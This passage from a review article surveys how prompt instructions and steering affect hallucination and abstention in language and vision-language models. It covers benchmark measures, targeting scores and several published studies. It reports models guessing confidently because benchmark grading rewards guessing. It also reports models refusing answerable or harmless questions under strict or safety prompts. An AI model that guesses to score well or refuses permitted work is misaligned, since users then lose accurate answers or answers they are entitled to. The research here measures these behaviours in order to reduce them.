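# Prompt instructions that keep language and multimodal models to the evidence, and how far they reduce unsupported answers

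## What counts as an unsupported answer, and how it is measured

A large language model answers a question by predicting, piece by piece, how the text is likely to continue. Multimodal models do the same with an image as part of the input. Both sometimes produce statements that are false or that the supplied material does not support, and the false statements read just like the true ones. Researchers call this hallucination. The easiest remedy is a sentence in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. An evidence-only instruction tells the model to use only the document or image supplied with the question. An uncertainty instruction tells it to say that it doesn't know, or not to guess. Contrastive decoding, a more technical remedy, adjusts the choice of each word by comparing two predictions from the same model.

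All of these instructions can reduce false answers simply by making a model say less. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never be wrong, and a four-word caption can mention few invented objects. A fall in false answers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many correct answers, or how much correct detail, were also lost.

### Three cases

Evidence is the text, image or other material that comes with a question and that the answer should be based on. An unsupported answer is a concrete claim that the evidence does not back up.

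In the simplest case, the model is given the evidence but its answer departs from it. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a news item reporting that a company's revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and a summary saying that the company exceeded expectations. Researchers who study summarization call such a contradiction of the source an intrinsic hallucination. They also object to extrinsic hallucinations, which are added statements that a reader cannot check against the source, even if they happen to be true. An instruction to use only the evidence prohibits both contradictions and additions.

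In other cases, the evidence does not contain the answer. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model names a capital anyway and adds a population of two million, which the document does not mention. The model should instead correct the question or abstain, meaning decline to give a concrete answer. The graders of *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, similarly counted an invented fact in reply to an unanswerable question as a hallucination, but did not count a cautious reply as one.

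Some answers are correct but unsupported. *Sufficient Context* (2024) studied models that answer from retrieved passages. When the passages did not contain enough information to answer a question, all of the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. But they also got a large portion of these questions right, presumably from memory. The study marked those answers correct, although someone who had told the model to use only the passages would want them withheld.

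When no evidence comes with the question, the model has only what it learned in training, and "unsupported" can only mean false. For example, a model makes this kind of error if it says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse.

The same answer can pass or fail depending on the standard. Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues argue that every test of hallucination needs an explicit rule for such conflicts, and that without one a claim such as "reduces hallucinations by 40%" is hard to interpret. An evidence-only instruction in effect gives the model that rule by ranking the document above memory. An uncertainty instruction tells the model what to do when the available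 sources fall short, but not which source to follow when they conflict.

### From probabilities to words

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt, the image if there is one, and the tokens written so far. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

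Researchers often use the logarithm of the probability instead. The log probabilities of successive tokens add up to the log probability of the whole answer, and differences are easy to interpret. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.69 means the token's probability has roughly doubled.

A decoding method chooses each token using the model's probabilities. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the answer is Canberra every time. Sampling from the same model draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about three answers in ten will be Sydney. Researchers comparing two remedies therefore have to use the same decoding method for both, or they may mistake a difference caused by sampling for an effect of a remedy.

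Chat products usually give a model two kinds of prompt. The system prompt comes from the developer and normally stays in place for the whole conversation. The user prompt contains the user's question and any attached document or image. The model receives both as parts of one input, and an instruction in either can work only by changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

In a typical multimodal model, the image is only an input, and a language model trained mostly on text writes the answer. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, trace false objects to this design, because the language model has a language prior, an expectation of which words usually follow, whatever the picture shows. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, illustrate this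 prior with the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", written for a picture with no fork. A classifier given only the image did not predict a fork, but a language model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first.

A more direct test of this is to replace the photograph with a blank gray image, keep the caption, and check whether the model still predicts the same object. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this check to sort false objects. Those the model still predicts with the gray image probably come from the language side, while the others mostly reflect trouble in reading the picture.

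### Counting errors and abstentions

*Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusal to answer and treats it as a matter of degree, with hedged replies such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." somewhere in the middle. Counting requires a sharper line, so the measures here count a reply as an abstention only if it declines to name an answer. A hedged reply that names one counts as an answer.

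Suppose we know, for each question, whether the model abstained and whether its answer was, or would have been, correct. Let R and W be the numbers of right and wrong answers it gave, r and w the numbers of right and wrong answers it withheld, and N the total number of questions. The usual measures are calculated from these counts.

We can't normally measure r and w, because an abstention contains no answer to grade. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures them with a two-stage test. The model first chooses whether to answer or abstain. After each abstention, it must give its best guess, which the researchers grade like any other answer.

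An invented example illustrates the measures. A model that must answer 100 questions gets 60 right and 40 wrong. After receiving an uncertainty instruction, it withholds 30 answers. If the withholding is targeted, 24 of the 30 would have been wrong. If it is random, the 30 have the same error rate as the full set, so 12 would have been wrong and 18 right.

| Measure | Formula | No abstention | Targeted | Random |
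|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (R + W) / N | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Error rate among answers | W / (R + W) | 40% | 23% | 40% |
| Errors per question asked | W / N | 40% | 16% | 28% |
| Share of would-be errors withheld | w / (W + w) | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| Share of correct answers kept | R / (R + r) | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| Targeting score J | sum of the two shares above, minus 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the random version, errors per question asked fall from 40% to 28%, although the model has not shown that it can tell which of its answers are bad. Errors per question equal coverage times the error rate among answers, so answering fewer questions lowers them if that error rate stays the same. A study that reports only errors per question can therefore make declining questions at random look like an improvement in accuracy.

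J is the share of would-be errors withheld minus the share of would-be correct answers withheld, so it gives no credit for abstaining indiscriminately. If the two shares are equal, J is 0 and the mix of right and wrong answers among those given does not change. A model that never abstains scores 0, and so does one that always abstains. A model that withholds all its errors and none of its correct answers scores 1, and one that withholds a larger share of its correct answers than of its errors gets a negative score.

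But J should not be reported alone either, because it does not account for how common errors are. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and the instruction withholds the same 60% of errors and keeps the same 90% of correct answers, J is still 0.5. The instruction now stops 30 errors but also withholds 95 correct answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful an error is compared with a missing answer, which has to be judged for each application. Some studies build that judgment into a single score, such as decision utility, which credits correct answers and justified abstentions alike.

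The two-stage test also assumes that the forced guess is the answer the model would have given if it had not been allowed to abstain. This seems reasonable for short factual questions but less so for long answers, where a second request may produce quite different text. The test also needs questions with known answers. When the evidence does not contain the answer, every concrete reply is unsupported and no forced guess can be correct. Evaluators can instead measure the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains and the share of answerable questions it still answers.

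### Tests for images

*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, divides false claims about images into three types: an object that is not there, a wrong attribute such as color or number, and a wrong relation between objects. Most tests cover the first type, which is the easiest to check. No single measure has become standard, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, and researchers tend to report the two oldest, POPE and CHAIR, together.

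**POPE** consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) took 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday scenes in which annotators had marked objects of 80 types. They wrote six questions for each photograph, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones. POPE has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version picks them by chance, the popular version picks the objects most frequent in the whole collection, and the adversarial version picks those that most often appear with the objects in the picture (a mouse, say, when there is a keyboard). The adversarial version is the hardest test of whether a model answers from learned associations instead of the image. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models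 in the original study, fell from 88.7% accuracy on the random version to 74.4% on the adversarial one.

The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "Yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "Yes"). F1 can make a useless model look better than it is. MultiModal-GPT answered "Yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial versions, which gave it a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%. Its accuracy was 50%, no better than random guessing. Li and colleagues therefore also report how often each model answers "Yes".

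POPE has no category for abstention, and a "No" is a claim that the object is absent. The scoring looks for the words "Yes" and "No", and Li and colleagues acknowledge that replies containing neither can be graded wrongly. This is a minor problem in ordinary use but a serious one for uncertainty instructions, which are meant to produce replies such as "I can't tell from this picture".

Some of POPE's labels are also wrong or ambiguous. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel the images. Among questions labelled "Yes", 9.3% of the labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Among "No" questions, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. Correcting the labels changed the models' ranking, and InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 by average F1. *SpecLook* (2026), which describes a method for deciding where in an image a model should look, shows how much label errors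 can matter for an accurate system. Under POPE's original labels, 234 of the system's answers after a single view counted as wrong. With the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions, and 56 were still clear errors. A difference of a point or two on the original POPE is therefore weak evidence, especially as many models already get more than 90% of both kinds of question right.

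**CHAIR** (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies to free descriptions. A program picks out the object words in a caption, maps synonyms to the 80 MSCOCO types ("player" becomes "person") and compares the result with the objects that annotators marked or mentioned in their own captions. There are two scores:

CHAIR per object mentioned = false objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

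CHAIR per caption = captions with at least one false object / all captions

The caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" mentions three objects, one of which is false because the picture has no bench. It scores 0.33 on the first measure and 1 on the second, the per-caption score. *THRONE* (2024), a later benchmark, notes that the per-caption score is the same whether a caption contains one invented object or six. Neither score counts false objects outside the 80 types or real objects described with the wrong color.

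The more important weakness for judging prompts is that CHAIR depends heavily on how much the model writes. Li and colleagues asked the model LLaVA to "Generate a short caption of the image" and, separately, to "Provide a brief description of the given image". Neither prompt mentions accuracy. With the second wording, the average length rose from 64 words to 91, the share of false objects from 10.5% to 18.8%, and the share of captions with a false object from 32.7% to 62.7%. An instruction to report only what is visible could therefore improve CHAIR just by shortening the caption. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) also points out that overly cautious captions can earn a low score by leaving out many real objects. More careful studies now report caption length and object recall, the share of objects in the image that the captions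 mention, alongside CHAIR. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), for example, reports both.

**AMBER** builds this second figure into the test. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, collected 1,004 images and annotated 337 types of object, about four times as many as CHAIR's list. The prompt is "Describe this image." For each description they compute CHAIR per object mentioned, and also

Cover = annotated objects that the description mentions / all annotated objects

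This is what coverage means for captions. A third figure, Hal, is the share of descriptions with at least one false object. Among the nine models from 2023 that Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-4V had the lowest CHAIR (4.6%) and the highest Cover (67.1%), yet 30.7% of its descriptions contained a false object. The share for Qwen-VL was lower, at 23.6%, but it covered only 49.4% of the objects. Fuller descriptions give a model more chances to name a false object, and when they cut the descriptions off at different points, both Cover and Hal rose with length.

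The software that extracts objects may read "water bottle" as a mention of water and count water as an object that isn't in the image. AMBER tests attributes and relations only through yes/no questions. The correct answer to all of its questions about whether an object exists is "No", so a model that always answered "No" would get full marks on that part. Wang and colleagues' combined score averages 1 − CHAIR and the F1 from the yes/no questions. It leaves out Cover, so a prompt that only made descriptions sparser could raise it.

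## How an instruction in the prompt changes a model's answer

An instruction works by changing the probabilities of the words in the answer. The instruction effect measures this change for a single word w:

instruction effect on w = log p(w) with the instruction − log p(w) without it

A positive effect makes a word more likely and, because the probabilities add up to 1, makes others less likely. The choice between two answers depends on the difference between the instruction's effects on them.

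In an invented example, a user asks a model what a restaurant critic ate first, but the critic's review doesn't say. Each possible answer is one token, and the model gives "toast" a probability of 70%, "carpaccio" 29% and "UNKNOWN" 1%. We then add an instruction to reply "UNKNOWN" if the review does not contain the answer. This raises the logit of "UNKNOWN" by 4 relative to the logits of the two dishes. To get the new probabilities, we multiply the 1% by e^4, which is about 55, and divide all three numbers by their new total.

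| Answer | No instruction | Effect of +4 | Effect of +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| toast | 70% | 46% | 28% |
| carpaccio | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| UNKNOWN | 1% | 36% | 60% |

(After the division, the log probability of "UNKNOWN" in the +4 column has risen by about 3.6 and that of each dish has fallen by about 0.4, which makes a difference of 4.)

With an effect of 4, "toast" is still the most likely answer, so greedy decoding produces the same unsupported answer as before. With an effect of 5, it produces "UNKNOWN". The switch happens at log(70/1), or 4.25. Sampling changes gradually, and with an effect of 4 it would already produce "UNKNOWN" in more than a third of replies.

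The starting probabilities matter just as much, so the same wording can change the answer to one question and have no effect on another. On another question the model might give its most likely answer 40% and "UNKNOWN" 10%. The tipping point is then only 1.4, and an effect of 4 raises "UNKNOWN" to 86%.

If an instruction raised the likelihood of abstention equally on every question, it would mostly remove answers that were only slightly more likely than abstention. This is useful if those answers tend to be wrong, but a false answer that was much more likely than abstention would remain. To remove that too, the instruction must have a larger effect when the evidence is missing than when it is present.

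### Why models guess when nothing tells them otherwise

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The paper attributes such guesses to the two stages of training.

A model first learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern, so the model can't infer them from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that after this stage, a model should get at least roughly as large a share of such facts wrong as the share that appears only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays.

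The second stage is supposed to remove errors like these, but developers judge the results with tests that mostly give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so guessing is the better policy however small p is. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its scoring guide, an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair answer containing false claims.

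A penalty for wrong answers changes the best policy. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

This is more than 0 only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make a test-taker answer only above a chosen confidence t, we set k/(1 + k) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

k = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but by their formula 2 points correspond to 67%.) Credit for abstaining also raises the threshold. With a penalty of k points and c points for "I don't know", answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability p of being correct is above (k + c)/(1 + k).

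Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions. A single model could then do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. When the threshold is not stated, a cautious model does best if wrong answers are penalized heavily and a less cautious one does best if they are penalized lightly, and developers can't agree on which to build.

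Kalai and colleagues show that under ordinary grading, guessing gives a model a higher expected score than declining to answer. They did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them, so their work does not establish how much of any particular model's guessing comes from such grading. They also leave open whether current models would follow a stated confidence threshold, which requires a model to have some internal measure of confidence and use it when deciding whether to answer.

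Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. It got 63.7% right when it had to choose. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each choice and rescaled these probabilities to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. They then repeated the test with a fifth option, abstaining, and told the model to pick it "If you don't see a clearly correct answer".

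With the instruction, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 36.3% of all questions to 13.4%. But the error rate among the answers it gave fell only from 36.3% to 30.9%. If we assume the answers it withheld were the same as its first-round choices, it withheld 63% of its wrong answers and 53% of its correct ones, for a targeting score J of about 0.10. These figures are approximate because the model's preferred option changed between rounds on 18% of questions.

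Confidence in the first round still predicted abstention in the second far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. So the model used its confidence to decide when to abstain, but its abstentions were only weakly targeted.

Kumaran and colleagues also varied a confidence threshold in the prompt from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it did not apply the number literally. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The same prompt barely worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, where it should always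 abstain. An instruction's effect therefore depends on the model and on the exact wording, even when the meaning stays the same.

### What happens inside the model

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. To find out how activations encode a property, researchers often average them over two groups of inputs, such as answerable and unanswerable questions, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. They can then measure how far along this direction a new input's activations lie, or steer the model by adding the direction to its activations as it runs.

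In an early study, *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety prompts, which tell a model to refuse harmful requests, help the model recognize harm or only make it more likely to refuse. They had ChatGPT write 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in matched pairs, such as one about capturing a person and one about capturing moments with a camera, and gave them to eight small chat models. Even without a safety prompt, the models' activations for harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups. Adding a safety prompt did not noticeably separate the groups further, but it moved both in a direction associated with more refusals.

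The results differed greatly between models. Without a safety prompt, Mistral-instruct-v0.2 complied with 27% of the harmful questions. With the official prompt for Llama 2, it complied with none, and its refusals of harmless questions rose only from 0 to 2%. Llama-2-chat already refused all the harmful questions without the prompt, and adding it raised refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 21%. These are old models, and the pictures of their activations show only two dimensions out of thousands. Still, the finding suggests that an uncertainty instruction could make a model more likely to abstain on every question without making it better at telling which ones it should decline.

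There is evidence that models represent this distinction. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used four collections of questions about passages, in which half the questions had no answer in the passage. They computed many candidate directions in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B and kept the one that most increased the probability of the first token of "unanswerable". On new questions from the same collection, this direction separated answerable from unanswerable ones with F1 scores of 76% to 96%.

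Lavi and colleagues used labelled examples to find a direction in the models' activations that indicates whether a passage answers a question. This direction identified unanswerable questions better than the models' own replies did, even when the prompt told the models to say "unanswerable" if the passage had no answer. Some of the information in the activations was evidently not reaching the output. The comparison favors the direction, though, because the prompt contained no labelled examples. The direction also needed a new cutoff for each collection of questions other than the one it was derived from to work well.

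Steering with the direction pushed the models towards abstention on all questions alike, so it was much less selective than using the direction to detect unanswerable questions. At the highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. When Lavi and colleagues subtracted the direction instead, the models abstained on 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively.

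A model can also express doubt while answering. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared the doubt in a model's wording with how much its answers vary. To measure the variation, they sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated how widely the probability was spread over the groups. The two measures were only weakly correlated in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at 0.28 to 0.34 on average. The models often sounded certain about answers that changed from one sample to the next.

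Ji and colleagues found a direction for expressed doubt by comparing questions that a model answered hesitantly with questions it answered firmly. Adding the direction made the wording more hesitant, and subtracting it made the wording firmer. They then added it only when they detected a likely false answer, and added more of it when the wording expressed much less doubt than the variation in the model's answers suggested. For Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three sets of questions, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% of questions to 22.3%. All wrong answers, including hedged ones, fell from 32.4% to 25.7%, and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. If the remaining answers stayed the same, the method withheld about 21% of the errors and 4% of the correct answers. It probably lost so few correct answers because it adjusted the change for each question instead of applying the same change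 to all of them.

Some of the improvement did not depend on which direction was used. Ji and colleagues repeated the test with random directions of the same size on two question sets. On NQ-Open, confident errors fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random directions and to 26.2% with the real one. On TriviaQA, they fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random directions and to 19.0% with the real one, so random disturbance accounted for most of the gain on that set.

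Kumaran and colleagues used steering to test whether confidence causes a model to answer or abstain. They derived a steering direction for Gemma 3 27B from 50 questions it had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and applied it to 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. They estimated that about two thirds of the effect came from a shift in probability between the real answers and the abstention option, and about a quarter from a change in how the model turned a given level of confidence into a decision.

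This is strong evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in being right. The researchers defined high confidence by how far the best answer was ahead of abstaining, so the direction may partly encode a preference for answering at all. The accuracy figures are consistent with this. Switching from the strongest low-confidence push to the strongest high-confidence push raised coverage from 33.5% to 93%, but accuracy among the answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If the model had been withholding mainly wrong answers, accuracy should have fallen much further.

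Instructions about one kind of abstention might also affect others. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) derived separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about things the model cannot know, and harmful requests. They derived each direction from pairs of questions that differed only in the relevant phrase, such as the name of a real or an invented novel in "Who wrote the novel...?". In Qwen3-4B, adding or subtracting a direction in the middle layers changed abstention on the kind of question it was derived from, while random directions had no effect.

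The three directions overlapped only slightly (their cosine similarities were between 0.09 and 0.19, where 1 would mean the same direction), but enough to interfere with one another. Without steering, the model's answer expressed uncertainty about who played a film character. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model named an actress who does not exist. The interference did not always go both ways. The direction for ambiguous questions affected abstention about unknown things but not refusals of harmful requests. Itai and colleagues tested the directions on questions built in the same way as those used to derive them, so we don't know how far the results apply to ordinary prompts.

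Most of these experiments change the activations directly and so bypass the instruction. Zheng and colleagues traced the effect of a prompt's wording, but for safety prompts. It is a reasonable guess that uncertainty instructions push the activations in a similar way. One result suggests that this push alone may not be enough. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) found that in one of three video models, steering towards abstention worked only when the prompt also invited "I don't know".

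### Five kinds of instruction

Instructions for keeping a model to the evidence differ in what they act on. The table gives one wording of each kind. The second comes from Lavi and colleagues, the fourth comes from Kalai and colleagues, and the others are typical phrasings.

| Kind | Example | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction to the evidence | "Use only the passage below." | Which material an answer may draw on |
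| Permission to abstain | "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'" | The probability of an abstention |
| Ban on guessing | "Do not guess." | The probability of poorly supported answers |
| Stated rewards and penalties | "mistakes are penalized t/(1-t) points" | How much confidence an answer requires |
| Demand for a quotation | "Quote the sentence that supports your answer." | The text that accompanies the answer |

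An instruction to use only the evidence makes answers from memory less likely, but it does not specify what to write when the passage has no answer. If every concrete answer becomes less likely by the same factor, and no abstention becomes more likely than the top one, the model still gives the answer that was most likely before. An instruction not to guess leaves the same gap, which permission to abstain fills by giving the model a reply to use.

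It helps if the prompt specifies a fixed word for abstaining. Without one, the model spreads the probability of abstaining over many phrasings, such as "I don't know" and "The text doesn't say". Greedy decoding can then produce a concrete answer because it is more likely than any one of these phrasings, even if abstention is more likely overall. A fixed word also makes abstentions easy to count.

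A demand for a quotation works differently. A model predicts each token from everything before it, so if the quotation comes first, the model writes its answer with the relevant sentence repeated just before it. A quotation that comes after the answer can't change it, though the demand for one may have influenced the answer because it was already in the prompt. In either case, a program can check whether the quoted words appear in the passage. This catches invented quotations but not genuine ones that fail to support the answer.

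Most real prompts combine several kinds of instruction, so it is hard to tell which ones affect the answer. In their abstention prompt, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to be careful, gave it the option to abstain and added that "It's better to be safe than sorry". They also falsely warned it that some questions might have no correct option. Any of these sentences could have contributed to the 56.6% abstention rate, and the false warning may have contributed a lot. Researchers would have to remove one sentence at a time and measure the abstention rate again to find out how much each contributed.

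### When a demand for brevity does harm

Instructions that have nothing to do with evidence can also change how often a model is wrong. Giskard, a Paris company that tests AI systems, studied this with a multilingual benchmark called Phare. The hallucination part of the benchmark tests whether models present false content as true, how the wording of the prompt affects this, and whether models refute false claims such as conspiracy theories (*Phare*, 2025). People reviewed all the test samples, according to Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*.

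Giskard's testers compared requests for short answers with more neutral wordings. Instructions such as "answer this question briefly" made most of the models less reliable. The technology news site DIGIT reported that resistance to hallucination fell by 20% in the worst cases, meaning 20 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 84% to 64%, and GPT-4o's from 74% to 63%. Both models are now old, and the size of the effect may well be different for current ones. The Decoder, another news site, reported that many models also made more errors when users phrased their prompts very confidently.

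According to GovTech, Giskard speculates that a short answer leaves no room to point out and correct a false assumption. This is plausible for questions such as "In one sentence, how did Freedonia choose its capital?" A good answer has to explain that Freedonia is fictional, while a made-up story easily fits in one sentence. But the comparison of scores does not test this explanation.

Shorter image captions had fewer errors, as in Li and colleagues' test of LLaVA. But when a question is misleading, a longer answer may use the extra words to correct it. A prompt that demands short answers can reduce this problem by including a short way to abstain, such as the single word "unanswerable", although one word cannot explain what is wrong with the question.

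## Instructions to answer only from a supplied text

A model can answer a question about a passage from the passage itself or from what it learned in training. If the two agree, the answer doesn't show which one the model used. An instruction to use only the passage matters mainly when they disagree or when the passage lacks the answer. The model must be able to tell these two cases apart to respond correctly in both.

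Many studies add passages and an instruction at the same time, so they can't show how much the instruction contributed. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) kept the passages fixed and changed only the instruction. They built 959 multiple-choice questions, each with three short passages and "Insufficient information" as the fifth option. For a question about California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, one passage gives the correct figure, another gives the true figure for 2016, and the third falsely claims that the 2016 figure applied in 2015.

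Six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered the questions under two prompts, using greedy decoding. One prompt included no instructions on how to use the passages. The other told the models to answer "using only the supplied evidence" that applied to the exact case in the question, not to correct that evidence from outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if such evidence was missing or contradictory. Each cell below gives the average result without the instruction and then with it.

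| Passage supplied | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.7% → 91.3% | 1.2% → 7.9% | 0.2% → 0.8% |
| True, but about another year, place or entity | 56.8% → 7.0% | 31.0% → 15.2% | 12.2% → 77.9% |
| False | 17.9% → 13.9% | 75.7% → 72.9% | 6.4% → 13.2% |
| Correct and false together | 77.1% → 42.3% | 21.2% → 13.3% | 1.7% → 44.5% |

An answer counts as correct here if it is true, even if the passage supports a different one. The first row covers all the questions, and the other rows cover only questions that a model had answered correctly without a passage.

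### When the passage contains the answer

With the correct passage and no instruction, the models were almost always right, so the instruction had little to improve. Adding it lowered accuracy by 7.4 percentage points. Surprisingly, nearly all of the lost answers became wrong answers rather than abstentions. Most of the loss came from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which got 77.9% and 81.3% right with the instruction, while the other four models got between 93.0% and 99.4%. The prompt contained several rules, and the models had to reply with a single letter, so the extra rules may have confused some of them. The experiment can't show which rule was responsible.

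Models that answer in free text can also add claims that the passage doesn't support. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2024) tested four older models with the prompt "Please answer the following question given the following passages". Human annotators checked 544 responses to questions whose passages contained the answer. They found 85.3% fully supported, 9% partly supported and 5.7% not supported at all. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the band One Direction came from London. It also mentioned Mullingar, which was correct but not in the passage.

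*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark, which tests whether a long response stays with a supplied document while following the user's request. The benchmark has 1,719 tasks, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of benchmarks. Three language models judge first whether a response meets the request and then whether the document supports the response. The first check prevents a model from scoring well by writing almost nothing.

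Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early leader, scored 83.6% but is now long out of date. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version of the benchmark with the same tasks and newer judges, so scores may differ between versions because of the judges as well as the models. Every document contains what the request needs, so a high score doesn't show that a model would abstain if the answer were missing. It also doesn't show how much an instruction helps, which would require running the same tasks without the instruction and comparing the scores.

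A common objection to strict instructions is that they make models refuse questions they could have answered. Adlakha and colleagues measured this on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, supplying eight retrieved passages with each question. They added an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the answer was not in the passages and could not be inferred from them. When the right passage was among the eight, the instruction raised GPT-3.5's abstention rate from 2.2% to 39.0% and Llama 2's from 0.1% to 31.6%. Across all the questions, the average share of the reference answer's words that appeared in GPT-3.5's response fell from 58.0% to 34.1%.

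Some models lost less. Flan-T5, which had trained on many question-answering tasks, abstained on 6.0% of the same questions with the extra sentence. Alpaca almost never abstained, whatever the prompt or the passage. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) told models to reply "Not Provided" when a passage was insufficient. GPT-4 abstained on 16.0% of answerable questions, and three smaller models abstained on 10% to 12%. The study did not include a comparison without the instruction, so some of these abstentions might have happened anyway. In MisleadQA, where each passage was a single explicit claim, models abstained less than 1% of the time. With a strict instruction, the share of answerable questions that models decline thus ranges from almost nothing to a third or more, and the worst results come from models that are now old.

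Models may also reject sound inferences because the text doesn't state the conclusion. If so, they should abstain more often on questions that require combining two passages than on questions that one passage answers. Adlakha and colleagues' results give only weak support for this. When they supplied only the right passages, GPT-3.5 abstained on 47.4% of Natural Questions but on 25.5% of HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need two passages. For Llama 2, the figures were 57.8% and 61.5%. The collections differ in other ways, and the instruction explicitly allowed inference. An instruction to report only what the passage states might well lead to more abstentions.

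### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, studied this conflict by changing the facts in passages. One passage, for example, named a singer called Bosco instead of Lady Gaga as the headliner of the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from memory, and measured how often it kept to the old answer:

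memorization ratio = answers from memory / (answers from memory + answers from the passage)

They compared several prompts on text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, and Llama 2 7B.

| Prompt | text-davinci-003 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2% | 44.6% |
| Question ends "based on the given text" | 16.6% | 26.4% |
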